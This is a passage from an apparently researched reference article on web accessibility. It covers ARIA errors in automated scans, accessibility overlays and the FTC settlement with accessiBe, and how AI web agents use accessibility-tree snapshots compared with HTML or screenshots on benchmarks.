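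The scan also covers only home pages. But Davies (2026), in *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, tested 59,400 product pages from online shops with a different tool and found that 96% failed at least one automated WCAG check, almost exactly the share WebAIM found among home pages.

The more serious limit is that software misses many errors. In 2019, WebAIM estimated that automated tools can find only about a quarter of possible WCAG failures, and they are especially weak on ARIA. University of Minnesota Duluth's *Pope Tech/WAVE Error Rule Set* lists WAVE's 22 rules for errors, of which only two name ARIA, one for broken menus and one for broken references. According to the university's *Pope Tech/WAVE ARIA Rule Set*, WAVE puts ARIA buttons, labels and hidden regions in a separate category, where most items need a person to judge them. A dead "Place order" button, a link with the wrong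 label and a hidden link that still takes focus may therefore add nothing to a page's error count.

### Does ARIA cause the errors?

The menu example shows that the principle "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA" is sound. Agiledrop, a web development company, also cites the gap between 59.1 and 42 as support, but the averages don't demonstrate the principle. Pages that use ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA did not necessarily introduce the errors, as WebAIM has cautioned for years. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) repeats the warning.

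The kinds of error that WAVE finds support WebAIM's caution. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 34 instances of low-contrast text per page in 2026, about 60% of all errors. An ARIA attribute cannot change the colour of text. Low contrast and five other types (missing alternative text, missing form labels, empty links, empty buttons and missing document language) make up 96% of all errors. Broken menus and broken references can only be part of the remaining 4%, or about two errors per page, while the gap between pages with and without ARIA is 17.

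ARIA can indirectly affect some of the six main error types. A developer who relies on a misspelled `aria-labelledby` may leave a form field without a label. But a correct `aria-label` removes an error, because WebAIM counts the field as labelled. ARIA may, on balance, lower the number of errors.

Another WebAIM comparison shows that such a gap can arise without cause and effect. Modern pages should begin with a line that declares the document type as HTML5. In the scan by WebAIM (2025), pages with a valid declaration averaged 51.2 errors, against 48.6 for the rest. The declaration itself is unlikely to create barriers, but the pages that had one were also much larger, with an average of 1,302 elements against 705. Size alone may understate the effect of complexity, since WebAIM (2023) found that larger pages also had more errors per element.

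The trend over time also suggests that ARIA attributes are not a major source of the errors that WAVE counts. ARIA use grew sixfold between 2019 and 2026, while the average number of errors per page fell slightly, from 59.6 to 56.1. If ARIA attributes were a major source, the average should have risen steeply, unless developers fixed other errors at the same pace. They did fix some errors, such as missing alternative text, which fell from 68% of pages to 53.1%.

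Judging by the group averages, about half of the latest increase also came from pages without ARIA, which made up less than a fifth of the sample. Their average rose from 27 errors in 2025 to 42 in 2026, while the average for pages with ARIA rose from 57 to 59.1. The pages in each group change from year to year, so some of this could come from cleaner pages adopting ARIA and switching groups.

Researchers could get better evidence than WebAIM's published averages by comparing pages that differ in their use of ARIA but have the same size, type, advertising and script libraries. They could also count errors on individual pages before and after developers add ARIA. The most informative test would be to have blind people attempt tasks on a page with its original ARIA, with the ARIA removed, and with native HTML replacing the ARIA.

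There is direct evidence for some faults. In 2025, 35% of ARIA menus introduced barriers because they lacked the necessary markup or keyboard interactions, up from 28% in 2024 and 31% in 2023. The menu role itself causes these barriers, since without it the same links would have been an ordinary list. But only 4.5% of home pages had an ARIA menu, so this explains very little of the overall gap. HTTP Archive (2025), which runs automated tests on millions of sites, checks whether ARIA widgets have accessible names. The pass rate was 87% for tooltips but only 19% for progress bars, up from 1% in 2021. When a progress bar has no name, a blind user can learn that something is 40% complete but not what it is.

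So ARIA explains little of the error count, but the count also says little about how much harm ARIA does.

### Is AI-written code making it worse?

In its 2026 report, WebAIM suggested a cause for the year's decline. According to News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026), WebAIM said the trends "likely reflect" greater reliance on third-party frameworks and libraries and on "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". This is a reasonable guess, but the scan cannot test it because WAVE examines finished pages and does not record who or what wrote them.

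The 2026 results may not mark a new trend. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably treat the rise in the failure rate, from 94.8% to 95.9%, as normal variation. With a million pages, random sampling error is far too small to explain a change of 1.1 points, but changes in the list of sites could. The 2026 results also closely resemble those of 2024, when 95.9% of pages failed and the average was 56.8 errors per page, so 2025 may have been the unusual year.

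The growth in ARIA was not unusual either. Its use rose by 27% in the year to February 2026, compared with 29% in the year to February 2023, before AI coding tools were widespread. Page size did grow somewhat faster than usual. The average home page had 1,437 elements, about 14% more than in 2025, after annual increases of 7% to 12% in the three previous scans. Agiledrop gives the one-year rise as 22.5%, but that figure matches the growth over two years, from 1,173 elements in 2024. AI tools that produce bulky code could have caused the faster growth, but so could heavier advertising or larger component libraries.

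The data on frameworks fit the AI explanation poorly. AI coding tools often write for React and Next.js, and Wissiak notes that pages built with these frameworks had significantly fewer errors than average. This doesn't rule out AI-written code as a cause, because the same frameworks also did better than average in 2024, and professional teams may favour them.

AIMAC, a project built by the GAAD Foundation, an accessibility charity, and the software company ServiceNow, tests the code that AI models write. It asks dozens of models to create web pages, without mentioning accessibility in the prompts, then runs an automated checker on the results. Agiledrop reports that some models produced fairly clean pages and others made serious structural errors. The choice of model therefore matters, but the test cannot show whether AI does worse than people because it includes no pages that people wrote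 to the same brief.

In the survey that Nakamura reviews, more developers said AI-assisted coding helps accessibility (47%) than said it harms it (29%). A survey of 2,530 digital professionals by Level Access, which sells accessibility testing tools, suggests one way it could do harm. News Wire reports that 51% of the respondents who used AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. If teams produce pages faster than they can check them, more faults will reach users, even if the AI makes no more mistakes per page than a person would.

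## Why did accessibility overlays fail many of the people they were meant to help?

Site owners who cannot fix a page's markup can buy an overlay, a third-party script that tries to repair the page in each visitor's browser. The *Overlay Fact Sheet*, a statement by accessibility specialists who oppose overlays, dates the first such products to the late 1990s, when add-ons such as ReadSpeaker and Browsealoud read a site's text aloud. Later products let visitors change fonts and colours, and some newer ones also try to fix the code that assistive technology depends on. Those fixes change the accessibility tree, and many blind users say overlays have made sites harder to use.

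### From one line of code to a new tree

To install an overlay, the site owner adds one line of code, which makes every visitor's browser download the vendor's script along with the page. The script typically works like this:

1. It searches the DOM for elements that look faulty, such as images without alternative text or clickable `div` elements without a role.
2. It guesses what each element is from its class name, icon, position and nearby text. An image-recognition model may supply descriptions of pictures.
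3. It writes these guesses into the page as ARIA attributes and alternative text, and the browser updates the tree to match.
4. It adds a button that opens a settings menu, where visitors can enlarge text, change colours or stop animations.

Suppose a restaurant's page contains these two elements:

```html
<div class="icon-bag" onclick="openCart()"></div>
<img src="dish12.jpg">
```

An overlay might turn them into this:

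```html
<div class="icon-bag" onclick="openCart()"
     role="button" tabindex="0" aria-label="Shopping bag"></div>
<img src="dish12.jpg" alt="Brown bread on white ceramic plate">
```

The first change lets a screen reader user find the shopping bag. The second helps only if the picture shows bread. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, found this description on a picture of steak on a real site.

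That example comes from the FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe, an overlay vendor whose product, accessWidget, costs $490 a year for a small site. accessiBe's advertisements said that the settings menu covered about 30% of WCAG requirements, that an AI process handled the other 70% within 48 hours, and that the software would then rescan the site every 24 hours to repair anything new. The script doesn't change the site's own files, so the repairs disappear if the owner stops using it.

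### Where software has to guess

A script can repair only the faults it can find. In a statement on overlays, the European Commission said that software can detect failures for at most 30% of the criteria in WCAG 2.1. Even when a script finds a fault, it may be unable to determine the right repair. The table gives examples, mostly inferred from how browsers build the tree.

| Fault | Can a script find it? | Can it tell what the repair should be? |
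|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Usually, by comparing colours | Usually, by calculating a new colour |
| Missing document language | Yes | Usually, from the text |
| Text field without a label | Yes | Sometimes, from the words beside it |
| Image without alternative text | Yes | No, it must guess what the image shows and why it is there |
| `div` that works as a button | Often, if it responds to clicks | No, it could be a button, a tab or a menu |
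| Label that contradicts the visible text | Sometimes | No, either one could be wrong |
| Confusing reading order | Rarely | No, the right order depends on the meaning |

Language models have probably raised the limit on automation that the Commission described. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models judged criteria that previously needed a person, and a test in which ChatGPT repaired 37 of 39 faults on two sites. But only about 70% of faults on 88 sites proved fixable, and in another study models sometimes changed a page's meaning in edits presented as fixes.

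A wrongly guessed label can be worse than none because it hides the fact that information is missing. Someone who hears an unlabelled button at least knows this and can be careful.

### When the overlay and the screen reader collide

Most blind visitors already have a screen reader set up the way they like it. Some overlays add a second screen reader mode, so the visitor hears two voices at once. An overlay can also take over keys that the visitor's software uses for other commands. Overlays change the page after it has started to load, which can disrupt the routines of people who remember, say, that the search box is the second text field.

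Patrick Perdue, a blind radio enthusiast, regularly shopped at Ham Radio Outlet before the store installed accessiBe's overlay. He told the North Bay Business Journal (*For blind internet users, business website accessibility fixes can be worse*) that he could no longer find the search box or the headings he had relied on to navigate, and that the overlay hid the shopping cart and checkout buttons from his screen reader. This is one person's account, but he was comparing the same shop before and after the change.

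Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays*, collected broader evidence. They surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people about their experiences with overlays and interviewed 12 of them. More than half the respondents had met accessiBe's overlay, 45% AudioEye's and 36% UserWay's. Of the 34 who had used overlay features, 16 called them "not at all effective" and 8 "not very effective", while 7 chose "somewhat effective" and 3 "very effective". Respondents reported these problems most often on sites with overlays:

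| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrong reading or focus order | 64% |
| Fields with missing or wrong labels | 62% |
| Overlay's screen reader conflicting with their own | 51% |
| Missing or broken links | 49% |
| Poor keyboard access | 49% |

Twenty respondents (43%) had abandoned sites or visited them less because of overlays. Their most common reason was that the site had become less accessible, according to Shinohara's summary for *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), an article from CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington. People could not always leave, because some of the sites belonged to utility companies and similar providers.

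Some participants benefited from changing the font size or contrast. Others saw the appeal of a tool that could update many pages at once. The European Disability Forum and the International Association of Accessibility Professionals agree that such display settings help some people, but point out that browsers and devices already offer similar ones.

The survey is small, and its sample may lean towards critics because Makati and colleagues recruited through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, which had condemned accessiBe's marketing in a 2021 resolution. The evidence for the reported fall in visits to sites with overlays is also weaker than it looks, because the p-value of .028 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figure would give about .057, just above the usual threshold.

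It is also hard to tell which faults the overlays caused, because wrong labels and poor keyboard access are common on sites without overlays too, and owners of sites with these faults have more reason to buy one. The conflict between two screen readers does come from the overlay, since without it there would be only one.

### What the FTC alleged about accessiBe

In January 2025 the FTC published its complaint together with a proposed settlement. It accused accessiBe of making false or unsupported claims that its product could make any website comply with WCAG, and of passing off paid advertisements as independent reviews. The company settled without admitting these allegations, so they were never tested at trial. In *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025), the disability lawyer Lainey Feingold writes that the FTC "found" violations and fined the company, but the FTC describes the payment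 as redress for customers.

The FTC relied on manual tests of websites that had accessWidget installed. Among the faults it listed were these:

- A screen reader would read a picture of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate as "cooked food on green ceramic plate".
- A five-star rating came across as a "previous" button.
- A restaurant's dessert tab had the state "selected" while the page displayed appetisers.
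- In a mortgage calculator, a field that displayed a 20% down payment had the label "text".
- An online bookshop's code hid its featured books from blind visitors.

The complaint does not compare these pages with and without the widget, so some of the faults may have been there already, and readers cannot tell from the list how often the product made a page worse. This matters little for the FTC's case, because accessiBe had promised to fix those faults. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the websites they checked, including wrong labels, roles and image descriptions.

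The FTC alleged that accessiBe paid the design site Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review in September 2020 and approved it before publication. The site disclosed the partnership only after readers objected, and then in small print at the end of the article. accessiBe also allegedly paid $850 for a review on UX Planet and hired a marketing company to produce more articles and push criticism down Google's search results.

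The FTC made the order final on April 21, 2025. accessiBe had to pay $1 million and can no longer claim without evidence that its automated products can make or keep a website compliant, the FTC announced. It must also disclose its connections with reviewers. The order lasts 20 years and requires yearly compliance reports, according to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*. Each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

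The National Federation of the Blind supported the order. Its president argued in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (Riccobono, 2025) that exaggerated claims about accessibility tools hold back blind people's participation. Some critics wanted a stricter order, including Adrian Roselli, an accessibility consultant, who proposed requiring accessiBe to say in its marketing that the widget does not make sites compliant. In letters to commenters, the FTC (2025) declined to add this requirement because it thought the order already matched the claims it had challenged. Under the order, accessiBe can keep selling the widget without showing that it helps disabled people.

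### How do the vendors defend overlays?

accessiBe's *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, the company's response to the settlement, calls the complaint largely outdated, based on information from 2019 to 2022. It says outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors and that the FTC may have used flawed test methods. Some of this may be true, since websites and the widget both change. But accessiBe names neither the experts nor the sites they tested, and "many" leaves room for errors that they did reproduce. Makati and colleagues also found dissatisfied users in a study published in 2024.

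accessiBe adds that no customer has ever lost a court case because the widget failed to support the site's accessibility. A customer who settles hasn't lost a case either, though it may have paid a good deal. The company also relies on a ruling in New York, which it describes in accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility*. There a judge dismissed a lawsuit against a plastic surgeon after improvements to his site, and mentioned "the site's use of an accessibility widget" among them. The site also had better image descriptions, clearer navigation labels and a changed menu, and the surgeon had promised continued monitoring. accessiBe credits the widget with part of that work. Even so, the ruling does not show that a widget would have been enough on its own.

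An overlay does not guarantee protection from lawsuits, although some customers thought they were buying that protection. UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells accessibility services, counted 444 digital accessibility lawsuits in March 2026, and 114 of the defendants had an overlay widget. These figures don't show whether overlays make a lawsuit more or less likely, because that would require knowing how many comparable sites have one.

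Two groups of customers have sued the vendors. Three small businesses allege that they bought accessWidget because accessiBe promised full compliance and help with lawsuits, and were then sued anyway. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their claims but let the breach-of-contract claim continue. accessiBe's terms limited its liability to six months of fees or $50, whichever was greater. The judge held that this limit might not apply if the company had been grossly negligent, and pointed to the allegation about accessiBe's own testers.

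In the other case, the online florist BloomsyBox sued UserWay. BloomsyBox had bought a subscription in July 2023 and faced an accessibility lawsuit that December. By its account, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation*, UserWay told it to upgrade to an annual plan to get legal support, sent it a generic guide and closed the case within days. BloomsyBox later paid to settle the lawsuit. The magistrate judge recommended dismissing its contract claim against UserWay but letting the consumer fraud and negligent misrepresentation claims proceed, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025). At this stage, the courts in both cases assume that the customers' allegations are true, and neither has decided whether the overlays worked.

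The vendors' best argument is the one AudioEye's chief executive, David Moradi, made to the North Bay Business Journal: only automation could fix the web's millions of inaccessible sites. He is right that the problem is large, since nearly all leading home pages have detectable errors. But automation can also help developers find and repair faults in a site's own code, so the need for it does not by itself justify letting software publish unchecked guesses on a live site.

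### Can software check its own repairs?

Wanscher and colleagues built a repair tool that belongs to the user instead of the site owner. It is a browser extension that sends a page's style sheets to a language model on the user's computer and asks for additional styles to improve contrast, text size, spacing and similar features. Running the model locally keeps the user's browsing private. The extension doesn't change the site's code, and the user can undo its changes in one step.

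First they tested it without any automatic check. Six small models each worked on 20 live websites, ten with many faults and ten with a good reputation for accessibility. One model never produced usable styles. In the other 100 trials, the extension improved the page 24 times and made it worse 20 times. On the accessible sites, there were 14 improvements and 14 regressions. The models mostly improved font size and line height, which a single rule can change across a page. They did badly on contrast because they could not see the page, so they changed text colour without accounting for what was behind it.

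The researchers then built a loop that checks each edit:

1. Software audits the page and counts its faults.
2. The model proposes new styles, and the browser applies them.
3. The software audits the page again.
4. The loop keeps the styles only if the total has fallen and no new type of fault has appeared. Otherwise it removes them and tries again, up to three times.

The loop was tested on 42 pages, 30 of which had planted faults. The audit found all 57 faults and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean pages. The loop rejected all 126 styles from a program that proposed only harmful ones, and it fixed all 30 faulty pages when another program proposed correct repairs. Both programs were stand-ins for a language model, and no disabled people took part. The results show that the loop can block the kinds of harm it checks for, but not that a real model would supply good repairs.

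This would address some complaints about overlays, because users would choose the tool themselves and, at least by its own measurements, it could not worsen a page's contrast or text size. But it changes only styles, so it would not fix a wrong reading order or labels that are missing or wrong, the two problems that respondents to the survey by Makati and colleagues reported most often.

Extending the loop to ARIA, as Wanscher and colleagues propose, would be harder because automated checkers cannot determine whether a description is right. If the model described the chicken as "cooked food on green ceramic plate", the loop would keep the edit because it removed one detectable fault. The loop could also accept harmful style changes. Judging by the checks the paper lists, a rule that hid a low-contrast paragraph would probably pass, since hidden text has no contrast to measure. If the rule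 used `display:none`, it would also remove the paragraph from the accessibility tree. Wanscher and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can miss harms outside its checks, and they still want people to inspect some of the repairs it accepts.

### Who should be allowed to write guesses into the tree?

Any system that infers what a page means will sometimes be wrong. Overlays made this worse by writing their guesses into the same attributes that authors use. The tree does not record who wrote a name or how sure they were, so a screen reader announces a guess the same way it announces a label that the site's developer checked. An older research project, Social Accessibility, avoided this by keeping volunteers' descriptions outside the page, where assistive technology could fetch them, and leaving the original unchanged. A system built this way could mark guesses as guesses and let users turn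 them off.

Site owners also often miss an overlay's mistakes, because they pay for it but usually cannot hear what it does to the page. One person interviewed by Makati and colleagues said, "We're not the customer." Blind people can tell an owner that a checkout button has disappeared only if they can find a way to make contact, and the survey suggests that many leave instead. To know whether its repairs work, a vendor needs blind people to try real tasks with the script switched on and off.

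Overlays also create a security risk that better guesses would not remove. An overlay script can rename any control on the page, and the vendor can change the script at any time without the site owner's approval. accessiBe's home page, as reproduced in the FTC's complaint, claimed 167,743 customers. An attacker who took over a vendor's server could relabel buttons on thousands of sites at once, and a sighted owner would see nothing unusual on the screen. A repair tool in the user's browser carries a similar risk, because an extension that can edit every page could also falsify any of them. Software that proposes repairs for a site's developers to review before publishing can use the same guesses without permanent access to the live tree.

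## How do AI agents read pages through the tree, and does it serve them better than HTML or screenshots?

Web agents, like screen readers, now read the names that developers and overlays write into the accessibility tree. An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, an ordinary program that operates the browser. The model receives text or images from the harness and writes back a short command, which the harness carries out.

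### From a snapshot to a click

An agent that works from the tree repeats these steps until it finishes the task or reaches a limit:

1. The harness asks the browser for the accessibility tree of the current page.
2. It writes the tree out as text, known as a snapshot, and gives each element an identifier. It also keeps a record of which element on the page each identifier stands for.
3. It sends the model a prompt containing the user's task, the actions available, a record of recent steps and the snapshot.
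4. The model replies with an action and an identifier.
5. The harness looks up the identifier and performs the action in the browser.
6. The page changes, and the harness takes a new snapshot.

For the newsletter form at the start of this reference, a snapshot could look like this:

```
ref=1 form "Newsletter"
  ref=2 textbox "Email address" required
        description="One message a month"
  ref=3 checkbox "I accept the terms" not checked
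  ref=4 button "Subscribe"
```

To sign up, the model would write one command at each of three steps:

```
type(ref=2, "ana@example.com")
click(ref=3)
click(ref=4)
```

The layout follows an example in Vardanyan. Other tools use different punctuation, but the model always chooses an element from a list. An agent that works from a screenshot has to give a position instead, such as 420 pixels across and 318 down. Giving an accurate position is hard on a pop-up calendar, where each date may be only 24 pixels wide.

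Identifiers can go out of date between snapshots, for example when a script replaces a button. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on hospital paperwork, therefore has a harness with instructions for the model to use only identifiers from the current snapshot and never to guess. The instructions also cover noting facts the model will need later, such as a patient's ID number, because the prompt does not have room for every earlier page.

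### Snapshots in browsers, on desktops and on phones

Many researchers use shared software for this loop. BrowserGym provides a single interface to several collections of test tasks, and a related tool, AgentLab, runs the experiments. Playwright, Microsoft's browser automation library, often carries out the clicks and keystrokes.

Developers can also connect a model to a browser through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Microsoft's Playwright MCP and Google's Chrome DevTools MCP both supply tree snapshots with element references. Cloudflare, which runs browsers on its own servers for customers, added a service in July 2026 that returns the tree of any rendered page. Cloudflare's *New Browser Run endpoint for accessibility trees* (2026) recommends the tree to agent developers as a way to avoid the noise of HTML and the cost of screenshots.

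Sending a full snapshot at every step can be expensive, because providers usually charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). According to TinyFish, a web-agent company, the Playwright team ran the same task in two ways. The task used about 114,000 tokens through MCP, which puts the whole tree in the prompt each time, and about 27,000 through a command-line tool, which saves snapshots to disk and lets the agent read only the parts it needs. Google also offers a command-line version of its tools, and Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* describes it as the more token-efficient option.

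On a desktop, the harness reads the tree through the operating system's accessibility API instead of through the browser. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) built a layer that does this on macOS, with early support for Windows through UI Automation. Like a screen reader, the harness can press a button through the API without moving the mouse pointer to it. It can then read the tree again to check that, say, a box is now ticked. Android agents can also use Android's accessibility tree, or they can take screenshots and tap screen positions.

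Many agents combine formats. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model the tree and a screenshot with a numbered mark on every clickable element. The model could click, type, scroll, go back, search, or give an answer and stop. Numbered marks work well for a few buttons, but Vardanyan found that on a calendar they overlap until the screenshot is unreadable.

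### Does the tree work better than HTML?

Agent developers adopted the tree largely because HTML is long. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that choice still makes sense with recent models. The tests used WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, such as filling in a record or ordering a laptop. Each agent had at most 15 steps per task. The table gives the success rates of eight of the fifteen configurations. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

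| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 32.1% | Takes no images |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | Takes no images |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | Takes no images |
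| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| *Input tokens per step (GPT-5.1, high effort)* | *6,720* | *56,653* | *7,446* |

HTML helped the stronger models and hurt most of the weaker ones. More reasoning also made HTML more useful. For GPT-5.1, HTML added 17.5 percentage points at high reasoning effort but only 8.8 at low effort.

To find out why, Enomoto and colleagues counted the commands that the browser could not execute. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named nonexistent identifiers much more often. GPT-5.1 made this mistake barely more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided it when given a large thinking budget. They conclude that weaker models lose track in long inputs and invent identifiers.

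The stronger models also made fewer failed clicks on elements covered by other elements. The HTML in this experiment included style information about which elements lie on top of others, and the researchers think the stronger models used it to avoid covered buttons. This is plausible because the accessibility tree includes covered elements without marking them as covered. But the researchers didn't test the explanation by rerunning the tasks without the style information.

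The gains were also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.6 points overall, of which 11.8 came from filtering lists, which works out at about 39 more of the 60 filtering tasks. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained mostly on filtering and sorting lists, and did slightly worse with HTML on filling in forms. ServiceNow's list controls may simply be hard to use through the tree, in which case a site with better markup would show a smaller gap. (The paper's breakdown by task cannot be right for Qwen3-VL-235B. It gives a loss of 33.6 points on catalogue orders, which make up only 27% of the benchmark.)

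Formatting also accounts for some of the difference. The harness presented the tree as indented lines and the HTML with its usual tags. When Enomoto and colleagues put the tree into tags too, GPT-5.1's score with it rose to 60%, which cut HTML's advantage from 17.5 points to 13.3. When they indented the HTML instead, its advantage for Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7. Both models still scored higher with HTML.

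Whether HTML is worth using depends on how serious a failure would be. HTML took more than eight times as many tokens per step as the accessibility tree. Assuming both needed the same number of steps, GPT-5.1 at high effort used about six times as many input tokens per completed task with HTML.

Other ways to improve on a bare tree use fewer tokens. Adding a screenshot took only about 700 tokens and raised GPT-5.1's score at low effort from 49.1% to 55.8%, which equals its score at high effort with the tree alone. Adding the previous nine snapshots raised the high-effort score by 3 points. Adding only the changes between those snapshots gave the same gain with about a third of the tokens.

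### Does the tree work better than screenshots?

The clearest result in favour of the tree comes from HealthAdminBench. Bedi and colleagues built imitations of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service, and wrote 135 tasks, such as appealing against a refused claim. An agent passed a task only if it completed every part. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of the tasks with the tree and 14.8% with screenshots in the same harness. With Anthropic's own computer-use tool, which also works from screenshots, it completed 36.3%.

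So a better harness made up more than half the difference without the tree. Some of the rest may come from the test's design. The tree version gave the model commands for downloading and uploading files, which are missing from the list of commands for screenshots, and many tasks require moving documents between sites. The tree version also had unusually clean identifiers, taken from labels that developers add to a page for their own testing. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that real hospital and insurance sites rarely expose such identifiers.

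Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, found a smaller advantage for the tree on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks in programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. They ran Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model small enough for a company to host itself, on 358 tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeded. The model solved 7.0% of the tasks with screenshots and 15.6% with the tree.

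Each format failed in one of their examples, where the agent had to book a flight but a privacy dialog covered the booking form. Given the screenshot, the model recognised the dialog but kept giving the wrong coordinates for its buttons. The tree snapshot listed the dialog's buttons alongside the form behind them, so the model did not realise that the dialog was blocking the page and tried to use the form.

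Liu and colleagues tested adding the tree to an existing agent. They gave their tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a set of macOS tasks, though the paper doesn't name the model Codex used. Codex's success rate rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 percentage points on tasks where the applications had useful accessibility information and under 6 points where they didn't. Even the smaller gain may not come from the tree, because the tool also recognises text in screenshots.

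They also report gains for three other agents, but the comparison favours their tool. For each task, they took the best of three results, one without the tool and two with it, and compared it with the result without the tool. The best of the three can't be lower than the result without the tool, and luck alone would usually make it higher.

Public rankings are even less suitable for comparing formats. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) collects OSWorld results in which the best screenshot agent scored 41.4% and the best agent using only the tree scored 11.7%. But the screenshot agent used Gemini 2.5 and could take 50 steps, while the tree agent used the much older GPT-4 and could take 15. When the model and step limit were the same, the format made little difference. GPT-4o scored 10.6% with the tree alone and 10.9% with the tree and a screenshot.

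### How much do large trees slow agents down?

Abhyankar and colleagues also measured time. They used Agent S2, an open-source desktop agent, with GPT-4.1 as its main model, and chose one task for each of nine applications. Producing the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the window contained, and the model then had to read it. The number of steps changed as well:

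| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| VS Code (programming) | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| VLC (video) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chrome (web) | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Operating system settings and files | 8 | 5 | 5 |
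| GIMP (image editing) | 49 | 17 | 12 |

The agent with the tree used all 50 steps allowed on each of the three LibreOffice tasks. A spreadsheet can put thousands of cells into the tree, and the researchers cut the tree off at 10,000 tokens, which may have removed the cell the agent needed. With only one task per application, some of these differences could be chance, and it is hard to see why else numbered marks would reduce the spreadsheet task from 50 steps to 10.

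The waits can be shorter. Liu and colleagues' tool went through the tree in 0.24 to 0.85 seconds during a task they recorded in the video-call program Zoom on macOS, even when a calendar had expanded the tree to 468 elements. But the LibreOffice windows were probably larger, and the two teams used different operating systems and software.

Developers can also shorten the tree. Takeshita and colleagues name several faults in the snapshots that desktop agents commonly receive. The same control can appear more than once, long paragraphs take up space, invisible elements remain in the list, and nothing separates a dialog from the window behind it. Their program makes these changes before the model reads the snapshot:

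- It looks for dialogs, by finding elements that have newly appeared on an otherwise unchanged screen or that contain words such as "cookie", and lists them separately.
- It merges duplicates, drops irrelevant elements and shortens long text, except around words that also occur in the user's task.
- It groups what remains by area of the screen, such as the taskbar or the main content.

The result used 22% of the tokens and raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B from 15.6% to 20.7%. None of the three changes raised the success rate on its own. Removing duplicates and clutter left it at 15.6%, and each of the other two changes lowered it to 13.4%. This suggests that the model needed a clearer arrangement as well as a shorter text. The researchers wrote the rules by hand after studying 145 screens from the same applications, so the rules may work less well on unfamiliar software.

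### Why do some agents use only screenshots?

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 long tasks on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, tested all nine models with screenshots alone. The paper gives two main reasons. The first is that every platform can supply a screenshot, so all the agents get the same kind of input, whereas trees differ between applications and may be incomplete or missing. The second is a trend among developers towards agents that rely on visual input. Neither reason implies that screenshots produce better results. The benchmark's software can also supply the tree, but the paper reports no runs with it.

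The benchmark's scores show that recent models can manage without an accessibility tree. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 68.5% and GPT-6-Astra 66.1%, compared with 77.3% for people. GPT-6-Astra solved 87.5% of the 48 web tasks, while people solved 76.9%. The models did much worse on Apple's systems, where the best scores were 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS.

A tree might prevent some of the remaining errors. The agents sometimes clicked on a control next to the right one, which is less likely when the model can pick a name from a list. But the agents also forgot information while switching between programs or stopped before saving their work, and a list of controls would not prevent those errors.

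Screenshots are also the only option for some applications. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, an HTML element that holds a picture, and Vardanyan warns that individual items on it do not appear in the tree. The tree also lists a calendar icon without a name only as "button", though a person or a vision model may recognise the picture.

### When is the tree the better choice?

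The tree suits cheaper models and pages with clear labels and many small controls, especially long forms. Under these conditions, HTML did the most harm in the WorkArena tests, and screenshot agents are most likely to miss their targets. A strong model with a large budget may do better with HTML, at least if the HTML includes layout information and the task involves controls that the tree describes badly. Screenshots work better for drawings, canvases and applications with poor accessibility information.

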